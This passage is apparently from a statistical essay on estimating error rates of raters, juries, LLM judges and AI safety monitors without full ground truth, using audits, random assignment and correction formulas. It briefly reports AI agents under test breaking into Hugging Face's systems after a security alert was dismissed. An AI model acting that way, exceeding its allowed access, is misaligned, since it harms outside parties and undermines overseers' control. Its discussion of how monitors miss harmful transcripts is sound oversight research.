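Walter and Irwig applied the same model to data from three experienced readers who checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The estimated prevalence was 5.4%.

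| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Share of true cases missed | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Standard error of that share | 11.2 points | 17.1 points | 11.9 points |
| Share missed, judged by majority vote | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Scoring the readers against the majority vote again gives them lower error rates than the model does. But the standard errors are so large that reader 1 might have missed anywhere between about 1% and 45% of true cases. Only about 92 of the men had the condition, and all the information about misses comes from them. If one transcript in 10,000 were harmful, three monitors would each have to read about 920,000 transcripts to encounter as many harmful ones, which may be practical for automated monitors but hardly for people.

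Reader 2 looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the same data could arise if readers 1 and 3 made some of the same mistakes.

### Two raters and two populations

Two raters can be enough if they judge cases from two populations with different prevalences. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assume that each rater has the same error rates in both populations and that the raters err independently. Each population then provides three independent numbers, giving six in total for six unknowns: the two prevalences and two error rates for each rater. The mirror-image solution remains, so the raters must again be better than chance.

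Their example compares the Mantoux and Tine tests for tuberculosis in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. The estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. In the sanatorium study, bacterial cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these cases and the Tine test missed 3.3%.

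This is encouraging, but the culture results check only the misses. The independence assumption is also questionable in this example. Hui and Walter say independence is reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and Tine tests both rely on a skin reaction on the arm.

It might seem that a developer could create two populations by randomly splitting one stream of transcripts. This fails because the method learns from the difference in prevalence:

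difference in rater j's flag rate between the populations = (S_1 − S_2) × J_j

The Mantoux test was positive for 3.2% of people from the school district and 69.4% of those from the sanatorium. This 66-point difference fits a 69-point difference in prevalence and a J of 0.96. With a random split, S_1 equals S_2 and the right-hand side is zero whatever the value of J, so the second half of the stream repeats the three equations from the first. In a real sample, the two halves would differ slightly by chance, and the formulas would divide by that difference and give meaningless estimates.

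Random assignment helped in comparing investigators because it gave them groups with equal prevalence, but equal prevalence makes such groups useless here. A developer would have to use streams that differ in prevalence, such as transcripts from coding agents and from ordinary chats. But then the monitors' error rates may differ as well, because a harmful command in a coding session may be easier to spot than manipulation in a conversation.

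Confirming the flagged cases can also supply some of the missing information. Walter discusses this design for two medical tests in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*.

### Estimating how often juries are wrong

Nobody knows for certain which verdicts in criminal trials are correct, but the judge in a jury trial can say what verdict he or she would have given. Spencer (2007), in *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, used judges' answers to this question from 290 felony trials in Los Angeles, Washington, the Phoenix area and the Bronx in 2000 and 2001. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of these cases, compared with 80% in a 1950s study of more than 3,500 trials.

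Judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases, so their average error rate must be at least 11.5%. If they were equally accurate and erred independently, it would be 13%. Spencer treats 13% as a minimum for juries because judges are probably at least as accurate, and because judge and jury hear the same evidence and so are likely to be misled by the same things.

These figures don't show how many of the errors were wrongful convictions. To find out, Spencer added each side's rating of the evidence as weak, medium or strong, which increases the number of possible patterns from four to 36. His model assumes that the two verdicts are independent once the truth and both ratings are fixed. It gives these estimates:

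| | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 17% | 12% |
| Wrongful convictions per 100 trials | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Wrongful acquittals per 100 trials | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| Share of innocent defendants convicted | 25% | 37% |
| Share of guilty defendants acquitted | 14% | 2% |

If this is right, judges make fewer mistakes than juries overall but convict more innocent people. Both findings are uncertain, because the five-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of five points, and the difference in wrongful convictions could also easily be due to chance.

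A few trials can change the estimates substantially. In five cases, the jury rated the evidence as weak but convicted anyway. Excluding these cases lowers the estimated share of innocent defendants whom juries convict from 25% to 17%. (Spencer's text attributes this change to judges, but the figures match his estimates for juries.) The courts weren't a random sample, and Spencer warns against applying the results to any other trials.

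A more basic problem is that the model's "guilty" and "innocent" groups may not match who actually committed the crime. The model sorts defendants into the two groups that best explain the pattern of verdicts and ratings, and it uses no other information about what happened. The law requires both judge and jury to acquit when the proof is weak, even if they suspect that the defendant did it, so the "innocent" group may include guilty people against whom the evidence was poor. Spencer says the groups probably reflect a mixture of actual guilt and provable guilt. Similarly, if several monitors all react to alarming language, the model could sort transcripts by tone instead of harm.

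Spencer also reports that Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's method to burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s. They estimated that 92% of the burglary defendants and 81% of the car-theft defendants were guilty. They also estimated that judges would convict 0% of innocent defendants, but with a standard error of 40 percentage points. The shares of guilty defendants in the two groups were fairly close and few defendants were innocent, so the data contained very little information about wrongful convictions.

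### Which scores fit the counts?

In *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2024) does not use probability. He uses the counts of the raters' answers to work out which scores they could have got, considering only the batch they judged. Dawid and Skene's model, by contrast, treats the cases as a sample and estimates how raters tend to behave.

Each count must be the sum of two whole numbers. In the table for the three monitors, some of the 934 transcripts that only monitor 1 flagged are harmful and the rest are harmless. Without further assumptions, a great many ways of splitting the eight counts are possible. If the monitors' errors are exactly independent within the batch, only two sets of scores remain, the right one and its mirror image. His formula for S is the earlier equation, solved:

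S = ½ × [1 − T / √(T² + 4 × Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) × Cov(2,3))]

He tested the method on US census records, using small neural networks that predicted whether a person had a job. In one batch of 20,000 records, 10% had the rarer label. The formula estimated this share at 8.9%, and majority vote put it at 17.9%. His counts imply that the method put the three networks' true-positive rates at 49%, 61% and 75%, compared with actual rates of 50%, 60% and 69%.

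The networks' errors were nearly independent because Corrada-Emmanuel had designed them to be. He trained each network on different records and different columns of the data, after searching through about 100 ways of dividing the columns. A developer without the true answers couldn't repeat that search, because measuring whether errors are independent requires them.

Corrada-Emmanuel argues that the method can warn users when its assumption of independent errors fails. True scores are ratios of whole numbers, so an irrational square root means the errors weren't exactly independent. This is correct but of little practical use, because even raters with no common weakness will have slightly correlated errors in any one batch. In the three-monitor example, the exact average number of transcripts that all three flag is 336.9. Rounding it to 337 makes the square root irrational, although S still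 comes out at 10.0%. The warning would therefore appear almost every time, without showing whether the problem was trivial or serious. An impossible result, such as an error rate below zero, is a better warning.

He hopes the method will help with the problem of monitoring the monitors, since one can use it to grade a panel of AI graders without adding another layer of graders above them.

### Language models as raters

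Developers often have several language models score the same output, and some now use Dawid and Skene's method to combine the scores. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared it with a simple average, using five models that rated summaries, dialogue responses and translations. The table shows how closely the combined scores matched the order in which humans ranked the items, where 1 would be a perfect match:

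| | All 1,600 summaries | 50 summaries | All 360 responses | 50 responses | All 19,725 translations | 50 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Dawid and Skene's method improves on averaging the scores when there are many items, but with 50 items it gains little and does slightly worse on translations. On a five-point scale, the method needs 25 error rates for each model, so with five models and 50 summaries it has to estimate 125 rates from 250 scores. AGORA, Ahn's alternative, uses only five numbers per model, one for how strongly its scores follow quality and four for the cutoffs between adjacent scores. The comparison measures how well the combined scores rank items, not how accurate the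 estimated error rates are.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to yes-or-no verdicts to measure how uncertain a panel's verdict is after allowing for each model's tendencies. It uses whichever of the two mirror-image solutions agrees with the majority vote. If most of the panel were usually wrong, the estimated error rates would be reversed.

The cheapest way to get several labels is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez did this with seven models, which judged whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer. Each model rated each answer ten times with each of three prompts, giving 52,500 ratings in total. On the easier set of questions, ten ratings from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

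The researchers then estimated the error rates as if the ten ratings were independent, and compared the results with human labels. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, the estimated sum of the two error rates was too low, typically by 31 percentage points. Agreement between ratings counts as evidence of accuracy in this calculation, even when the model is repeating the same mistake.

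The estimates improved after adding a parameter for the correlation between a model's ratings of the same item, which requires at least five ratings per item. On the easier questions, the new 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value in 19 of 21 cases, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average. The estimates of S were more accurate for better models. They were off by an average of 2.7 points when J was above 0.8 and 34 points when it was below 0.2.

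Akkerhuis, de Mast and Erdmann consider this kind of difficulty unavoidable without a reliable standard for comparison, so they estimate only the random part of the error, which shows up as inconsistency. Asking several different models may reveal more, but *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without any assumption about how the models' errors are related, their answers are compatible with every S from 0% to 100%.

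Some researchers combine overlapping labels with a few human ones. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid and Skene's algorithm to classify code comments with only two language models. With two raters and one population, there are more unknowns than equations, however many categories there are, so the models' labels can't determine the error rates by themselves. The study therefore starts the algorithm from 400 human-labelled comments and builds in an expectation that the models are usually right. Its estimated error rates must depend heavily on those 400 labels.

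## Measuring error with a small checked sample

Sceptics of estimation without ground truth think an organisation needs some ground truth, but that a small amount can be enough. The GitHub study's need for 400 human labels is consistent with that view. If a labeller is wrong on 16% of her choices, checking 400 of them at random will usually give an estimate within 3.6 percentage points of the true rate, whether she made 4,000 choices or four million. This method doesn't require assuming that raters err independently or that misses come to light later.

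Few researchers do even this much checking. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on how language models express uncertainty. In 61 of them, an automated judge (a language model or a simpler text-matching program) decided which answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 compared the judge's verdicts with human judgments.

### Drawing the sample

An audit sample is a set of cases drawn at random and checked against the most reliable answers available. It has to include unflagged cases, because misses occur only among those.

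In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), AI agents played government offices, such as a treasury or a parliament, and a language model judge read 28,112 segments of the transcripts for signs of corruption. To check the judge, the researchers drew 200 segments at random, whether or not it had flagged them. At least three people rated each sampled segment without seeing the judge's verdict, and the researchers treated the majority view as the truth. By that standard, 82% of the judge's flags were right (its precision), and it caught 74% of the corrupt segments (its recall, or true-positive rate).

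Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the flag rate to the prevalence, here 0.74 / 0.82 = 0.90. The judge flags about nine segments for every ten that are corrupt, so S P and Kumaraguru conclude that their reported corruption rates are slightly too low. That is right for the share of segments, but their main results are shares of whole runs, and one sufficiently serious flag makes a run count as a failure. A run has about 150 segments. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments, independently of one another, it would flag at least one segment in nearly 80% of clean runs. The paper's stricter thresholds for counting a run reduce this risk, but the audit tested only the ordinary flags.

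### Correcting a raw rate

Once an audit has measured a judge's error rates, they can be used to correct its overall count. The usual formula starts from the familiar equation for the flag rate, with sensitivity as the name for the true-positive rate and specificity for one minus the false-positive rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

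and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the paper's main example, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of a model's answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 83.3%.

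With this judge, the raw score is too low for models that are right more than 75% of the time and too high for models that are right less often. A model that is right 30% of the time would score 48%. Raw scores also understate progress, since a ten-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only six points.

The correction divides by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a large J.

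For a monitor, the false-positive rate matters most. Monitor A flags 10% of transcripts, with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 7.4%, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 5%. If an audit overestimated the false-positive rate at 8.4%, the estimated prevalence would fall to 3.1%, and if it put the rate at 10%, the estimated prevalence would be zero.

### How many checks are enough?

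A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to allow for chance in the audit as well as in the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance:

[observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people have checked. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term.

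If the judge in the example grades 1,000 answers and people check 100 of each kind, the corrected 95% interval runs from about 74% to 93%. An interval that treated the judge's verdicts as correct would run from 77.5% to 82.5%, which is much narrower but excludes the true value. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with samples of this size, the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time.

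If people are checking answers anyway, a developer could simply report the share they find correct. This table compares the options when the judge has graded so many answers that its 80% is practically exact, and people check a random sample:

| How the developer uses the checked answers | Checks needed for a 95% interval 10 points wide |
|---|---|
| To measure the judge's error rates and correct its score | about 470 |
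| To calculate the share correct directly, ignoring the judge | about 210 |
| To do both in one estimate | about 150 |

The correction needs the most checks because it ignores how many of the checked answers were correct. The combined method, called prediction-powered inference, starts from that share and adjusts it for luck in the draw:

estimate = share correct among checked answers + λ × (judge's acceptance rate for all answers − its acceptance rate for checked answers)

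If the judge accepted a smaller share of the checked answers than of all answers, the checked ones were probably worse than average, so the estimate goes up. The weight λ is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. With unlimited verdicts, the judge reduces the number of human checks needed by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth. That reduction is 31% in this example but only about 15% for monitor A, whose flags are mostly wrong.

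*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests these estimators in simulations with 20 to 200 human labels per 2,000 answers. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the combined methods were more efficient than the correction, especially when the judge was poor.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction alone would beat direct checking. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the best case, when half the answers are correct. A judge with 95% for both helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, so it would not help estimate a rate of 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses, was good enough.

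The correction's advantage is that it doesn't require the checked cases to have the same prevalence as the new ones. Lee and colleagues simulated a new set in which half the answers were correct, and checked sets in which 25% to 75% were. The correction stayed unbiased throughout, but direct checking and prediction-powered inference did not. A developer can therefore check a set with plenty of deserving cases once and reuse it, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

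### When the error rates are known only within bounds

A small audit gives a range for each error rate. It might show that monitor A's true-positive rate is between 50% and 70%, and its false-positive rate between 5% and 8%. Putting the extremes into the formula gives a prevalence between 3.2% and 11.1%, a range too wide for most purposes.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to get a single figure. The method finds the prevalence and the two error rates that best fit both the human labels and the judge's much larger set of verdicts, considering only error rates within the ranges. This stops a few unlucky labels from pulling the estimate towards implausible values. But the estimate is biased if a range excludes the true error rate.

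The ranges are 75% credible intervals calculated from the same human labels, so they add no outside knowledge of the judge and the gains are modest. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that estimates separate error rates for cases where the judge is more confident and cases where it is less confident reduced it by up to about 30%.

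Their analysis also confirms that the false-positive rate matters a great deal when failures are rare. If 5% of cases deserve a flag, setting the false-positive rate one percentage point too high causes 19 times as much error as setting the true-positive rate one percentage point too high.

### Comparing two models with one calibration

When developers compare two models, measuring the judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them for both can badly distort the comparison, as Fiedler shows. For example, suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both but rejects 70% of the first model's wrong answers and only 60% of the second's. Their raw scores will be 72% and 75%. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 70% and 75%. The correction widens a false gap of three points to five because it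 divides the gap by J.

Fiedler tested real models on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimated differences in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction, one calibration for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
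| Correction, one calibration per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered inference, one calibration per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Shared calibration makes the wrong model look much better. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3, with J values of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen. Calibrating separately removes the false confidence, but dividing by such small J values makes the correction useless. Prediction-powered inference gets the direction of the difference between the models right but exaggerates its size.

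Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, both with intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the correction is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded the true difference.

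The judge's errors can also distort a comparison within one model's answers. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven ways of measuring a model's confidence by how well each separated correct answers from wrong ones. When a poor judge decided which answers were correct, the best of the seven often came out fourth to sixth. Random errors in the verdicts lower a good measure's score more than a bad one's, because a bad measure separates the answers poorly even when the verdicts are right.

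### The cost of rare misses

If reviewers read 300 unflagged transcripts and find nothing harmful, up to about 1% of unflagged transcripts could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. This is because, at a rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, when a check finds no harmful cases, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) similarly allows for its automatic scorer having a sensitivity below 100%, even where its audit found no misses.

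Whether a 1% limit is good enough depends on the amount of traffic. If monitor A's 9,000 unflagged transcripts had passed this test, they could still contain up to 90 harmful ones. Since the monitor caught 300, its true-positive rate would be at least 77%, which is a useful bound. But the sweep of 481 million transcripts left about 472 million unflagged, and 1% of those would be 4.7 million harmful transcripts. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require reading about 30,000 transcripts and finding none harmful, which would take 500 hours at a minute each.

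Reviewers can estimate misses more accurately from the same number of readings by sampling suspicious transcripts at a higher rate, as long as every transcript has a known chance of selection. Suppose 150 of monitor A's 200 misses are among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts it rated most suspicious. With 300 readings spread evenly over all 9,000 unflagged transcripts, the estimated number of misses would typically be off by about 77. With 150 readings from the suspicious group and 150 from the rest, the error would typically be about 59, the same as with 500 evenly spread readings. Reviewers would then be reading one in 6.7 of the suspicious transcripts and one in 53 of the others, so each harmful transcript they find would count as 6.7 misses in the suspicious group and 53 in the rest.

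### Planted cases

Planting test cases avoids the need to search for rare real ones. A manager can slip questions with known answers into a labeller's queue, and a developer can feed a monitor synthetic attacks. Even when real harm is very rare, a developer can write 100 attacks and measure the monitor's true-positive rate on them to within about ten percentage points.

The figure applies to planted cases, though, and real ones may be easier or harder. Planted questions for labellers need a known answer, so they tend to be clear-cut. A labeller who is right on 98% of lopsided pairs and 70% of close ones will have a measured error rate of 2% if all the planted pairs are lopsided. If close pairs make up four-fifths of her real work, her actual error rate is about 24%. She may also recognise planted questions and take more care over them.

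Synthetic attacks are limited to what their designers thought of, and a developer may have tuned the monitor on similar ones. Both problems make the test overstate how well the monitor catches real misbehaviour. The test can also understate this if designers work hard to disguise their attacks and real misbehaviour is poorly hidden.

A random audit can show whether synthetic attacks are realistic. If monitor A catches 80% of synthetic attacks, and reviewers find seven harmful transcripts in a random sample of 300 from the 9,000 it didn't flag, it has missed about 210 harmful transcripts. If it correctly flagged 300 others, its true-positive rate on real cases is about 59%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 78%. The 80% rate is above that interval, so the synthetic attacks were probably too easy.

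### Error rates that do not carry over

The main objection to calibrating a judge once and reusing the result is that its error rates depend on what it reads. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that read records of AI agents using the web and decided whether each agent had completed its task. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of successes in the shortest third of records, but between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that it doesn't show that length alone caused the drop. Even so, with a drop that large, a correction based mostly on short records would be badly wrong for long ones.

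They derive the resulting bias. Write TPR and FPR for the judge's error rates on the new agent's records, and TPR₀ and FPR₀ for those measured in the calibration. Then

bias = [true rate × (TPR − TPR₀) + (1 − true rate) × (FPR − FPR₀)] / J₀

where J₀ is TPR₀ − FPR₀. For example, if an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the judge recognised 80% of successes in the calibration but only 50% of this agent's, with a false-positive rate of 10% in both, the bias is 0.6 × (−0.3) / 0.7, or −26 points. The agent would get a corrected score of 34%. Checking more calibration cases would only make the wrong figure more precise. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority doesn't reliably help, because it makes the judge more consistently wrong on the records it usually gets wrong.

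Lee and colleagues correctly prove that the correction still works when prevalence changes, but their proof assumes that the judge's behaviour depends only on whether the answer is correct. Fiedler's biology results show that real judges violated this assumption when judging two models' answers to the same questions.

One remedy is to measure error rates separately for each type of record. Ameur and colleagues tried this in a simulation with 48 types, defined by length, kind of task and tool use. With 600 human labels, types with at least five successes and five failures made up only 21% of the new agent's records. Even with 4,800 labels, the estimated success rate was wrong by 7.7 percentage points on average.

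Their preferred reply is to audit the new material itself. It works in three steps:

1. Predict the truth of every new case from its features and the judge's verdict.
2. Check a random sample, in which each case had a known chance of selection, and record how far each prediction was from the truth.
3. Divide each of these differences by that case's chance of selection, and add them to the total of the predictions.

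For example, predictions might add up to 50 harmful transcripts in 1,000. Reviewers read a random 100, for which the predictions add up to five, and find eight harmful ones. Each transcript they read represents ten, so the shortfall of three in the sample scales to 30 across the full set, and the estimate rises to 80. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

With random checks of 12% of the new records, the average error in the 48-type simulation was about two points. In another simulation with four agents, the reused correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The audited estimates had a bias of less than 0.3 points. These results come from simulated agents and judges, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain, but the audit's lack of bias follows from how the sample is drawn. (It also depends on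 the reviewers being right.)

Most of the objection still stands, because the developer now has to check a sample from every new agent or stream of traffic, although monitors that get random shares of one stream could share an audit. Reviewers must also avoid stopping as soon as the result looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after each of 3,000 cases, all the intervals contained the true value in only 54% of simulations. Intervals designed for repeated recalculation did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

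### Stretching a few checked cases with machine learning

An audit large enough to measure a whole team's accuracy may contain only a handful of cases per person. *A Machine Learning Framework Towards Transparency in Experts' Decision Quality* (Dong, Saar-Tsechansky and Geva, 2021) gives a way to estimate each expert's accuracy in this situation, even if no two experts judge the same case.

The method first trains a separate model on each expert's past decisions, replacing decisions with the truth where it is known. For each expert, the models trained on the other experts then vote on that expert's cases. The expert's score is the share of cases where he or she agrees with the vote, with more weight on cases where the models are confident. Earlier research found that such scores rank experts well, but a score of 80% doesn't mean an expert is right 80% of the time.

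Dong and colleagues use the checked cases to convert each expert's score into an accuracy. They pool the cases and create artificial experts by reversing a known share of the correct answers. Reversing 10%, for example, gives an expert with exactly 90% accuracy. They score these artificial experts in the same way as the real ones, fit a line that relates score to accuracy, and apply it to the real experts' scores. The full method also calculates each expert's accuracy directly from their own checked cases. It then estimates which figure is more reliable and uses that one, or a blend if neither is clearly better.

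The researchers report improvements of up to 88% over the best alternative when few cases have been checked. They tested the method on real workers and on simulated experts, using data such as tax audits and film reviews for the simulations.

The method requires all experts to get the same mix of cases, so random assignment helps here too. Its weak point is that the artificial experts' mistakes are random, whereas real experts tend to make mistakes on hard cases. The models are less confident about hard cases, so a real mistake lowers the score by less than an artificial one, and the method will overestimate the expert's accuracy. A mistake that most experts make could even raise the score, since the models learn it from the experts' decisions.

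The method also estimates only overall accuracy, which reveals little about a monitor whose cases rarely deserve a flag.

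## Applying random assignment to labelling and monitoring data

Economists had to find hospitals and courts that happened to assign cases at random, but a developer can randomize assignment with a few lines of code that send each transcript to a randomly chosen monitor, or each pair of responses to a randomly chosen labeller. Even so, nobody seems to have published a study that uses random assignment to estimate the errors of labellers or AI monitors.

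The most closely related studies don't estimate how often labellers or monitors are wrong. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) draws on 501,540 ratings of online comments by 16,221 people, and compares people who rated the same comment. This shows which raters are harsher, but not which are wrong. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, compared comments that scored just above and just below an automated moderator's threshold for intervening, and measured how users behaved afterwards.

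What random assignment would yield for labellers and monitors therefore has to be derived, mostly from the identity S = TP + FN. The answer depends on which decisions somebody checks. If monitors A and B get random halves of the traffic, the possibilities are:

| What people check | What becomes known | Result for A and B | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The gap in flag rates | A flags 4 points more | Which monitor is better |
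| Misses that surface later | Each monitor's misses, and the gap in wrong flags | A has 1 point fewer misses and 3 points more wrong flags | S, which could be 3% to 9% |
| The flags | Each monitor's right and wrong flags, and the gap in misses | A has 3% right and 7% wrong, B has 2% and 4%, and A has 1 point fewer misses | S, which could be 3% to 93% |
| A random sample of all transcripts | Everything, within sampling error | S is 5%, A misses 2% and B misses 3% | Nothing, if the sample is large enough |

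The third row is closest to what AI companies already do, since their reviewers mostly read what the monitors flag.

### What reviewed flags reveal about misses

Suppose reviewers read every flag and judge it correctly, so that they know TP and FP for each monitor. Nobody opens the unflagged transcripts, but random assignment still makes TP + FN the same for both monitors, so

FN_j − FN_k = −(TP_j − TP_k)

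Per hundred transcripts, reviewers confirm three of A's flags and two of B's. Both monitors had the same number of harmful transcripts to find, so A misses one fewer per hundred. This applies Lemma 1 from the Michigan study in reverse.

The confirmed flags also show how the two true-positive rates compare. Each rate is TP / S, and S cancels when one is divided by the other, so A catches 1.5 times as large a share of the harmful transcripts as B does. Since A can't catch more than 100% of them, B catches at most 67% and misses at least a third. The developer can learn this without opening any transcript that B passed. Reviewed flags can never show that a monitor is good, though. If S were 20%, A would catch only 15% of the harmful transcripts and B only 10%.

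Reviewed flags also allow a stronger test of equal skill than the one economists used on radiologists. If A and B are equally skilled and A is only stricter, A's extra flags should be right less often than B's flags. That is the case here, since A makes four extra flags per hundred transcripts and only one of them is right, while a third of B's flags are right. If two of the four had been right, strictness alone couldn't have explained the difference.

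Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove the version of this result in which only unflagged cases can be checked. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the hearings at which a judge would see a risk assessment of the arrested person, and compared the judge's decisions with and without it. A flag was a demand for cash bail. How people would behave without cash bail was visible only for those who didn't have to post it, as in the second row of the table. They show that the differences in both kinds of error between the judge with the assessment and the judge without it can still be calculated, though the total error of either can't. (A line in their argument drops a minus sign, but the theorem is correct.) In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. They note that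 the same framework can compare different human decision-makers. Exchanging "flagged" and "unflagged" in the proof gives the result for reviewed flags.

The calculation is only as accurate as the reviewers' verdicts. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. OpenAI reports that on June 27 a security tool had raised an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's research environment. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run could continue. A tally of reviewers' verdicts might well have counted that alert as a false alarm.

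Reviewers can also confirm false alarms by mistake, which favours monitors that raise many of them. If reviewers wrongly confirm one false alarm in ten, A's lead in right flags appears to be 1.3 points instead of 1, because A raises more false alarms.

Hiding the source of each flag from reviewers should help. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that people who check an automated scanner see neither its output nor the result the researcher expects. It also recommends that researchers who check their own scanners shuffle the samples. Each reviewer should also get the same mix of A's and B's flags. In the simulations in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), judges respond differently to an algorithm's advice depending on how many of their cases come with it. Dividing the same cases differently among the judges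 changed the estimated effect of the advice by up to ten times for one group of defendants, and hardly at all for another.

Reviewers can read a random sample of each monitor's flags instead of all of them. The share of sampled flags that are right, multiplied by the monitor's flag rate, gives TP. If both monitors read a lot of traffic, about 116 flags from each would make the 1-point gap in misses twice its standard error. At 50 trajectories a week, the number that reaches Anthropic's researchers, this would take about five weeks. However, those 50 have already passed a second filter, so comparing them would show which combination of monitor and filter misses less. That may be what the developer cares about.

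### One audit for all the monitors

The only thing missing from the third row is S, and because S is the same for every monitor, one audit can supply it for all of them. Each monitor's misses are then

FN_j = S − TP_j

Suppose reviewers have read every flagged transcript among the 20,000 in the example and confirmed that 500 are harmful. They then read 1,000 of the 18,400 unflagged transcripts, drawn at random from both monitors' shares, and find 27 that are harmful. Scaled up to all 18,400, that is about 500 misses, so there are about 1,000 harmful transcripts in total and S is about 5%. A's misses are 5% − 3% = 2%, and B's are 5% − 2% = 3%.

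The audit leaves S uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, so A's true-positive rate could be between 51% and 74%, and B's between 34% and 49%. Sampling error in the audit can't change the ranking, though, because it shifts both monitors' estimated misses equally. If the audit puts S half a point too high, both estimates rise by half a point, and A's is still one point lower than B's.

Sharing saves the most checks when there are many labellers to compare. Auditing 40 labellers separately, with 1,000 unflagged items from each, would take 40,000 checks. If the labellers get random shares of the same queue, 1,000 checks in total give the same precision on S. Without random assignment, a labeller who received fewer harmful items than the others would wrongly appear to have missed more of them.

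The audit can also check some transcripts more often than others. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a design in which experts usually check the items that two coders disagree on and occasionally check those they agree on. The coders' errors can be related in any way, provided that the experts are right and every group of items has a known chance of being checked. Checking only disagreements would miss every item on which both coders made the same mistake.

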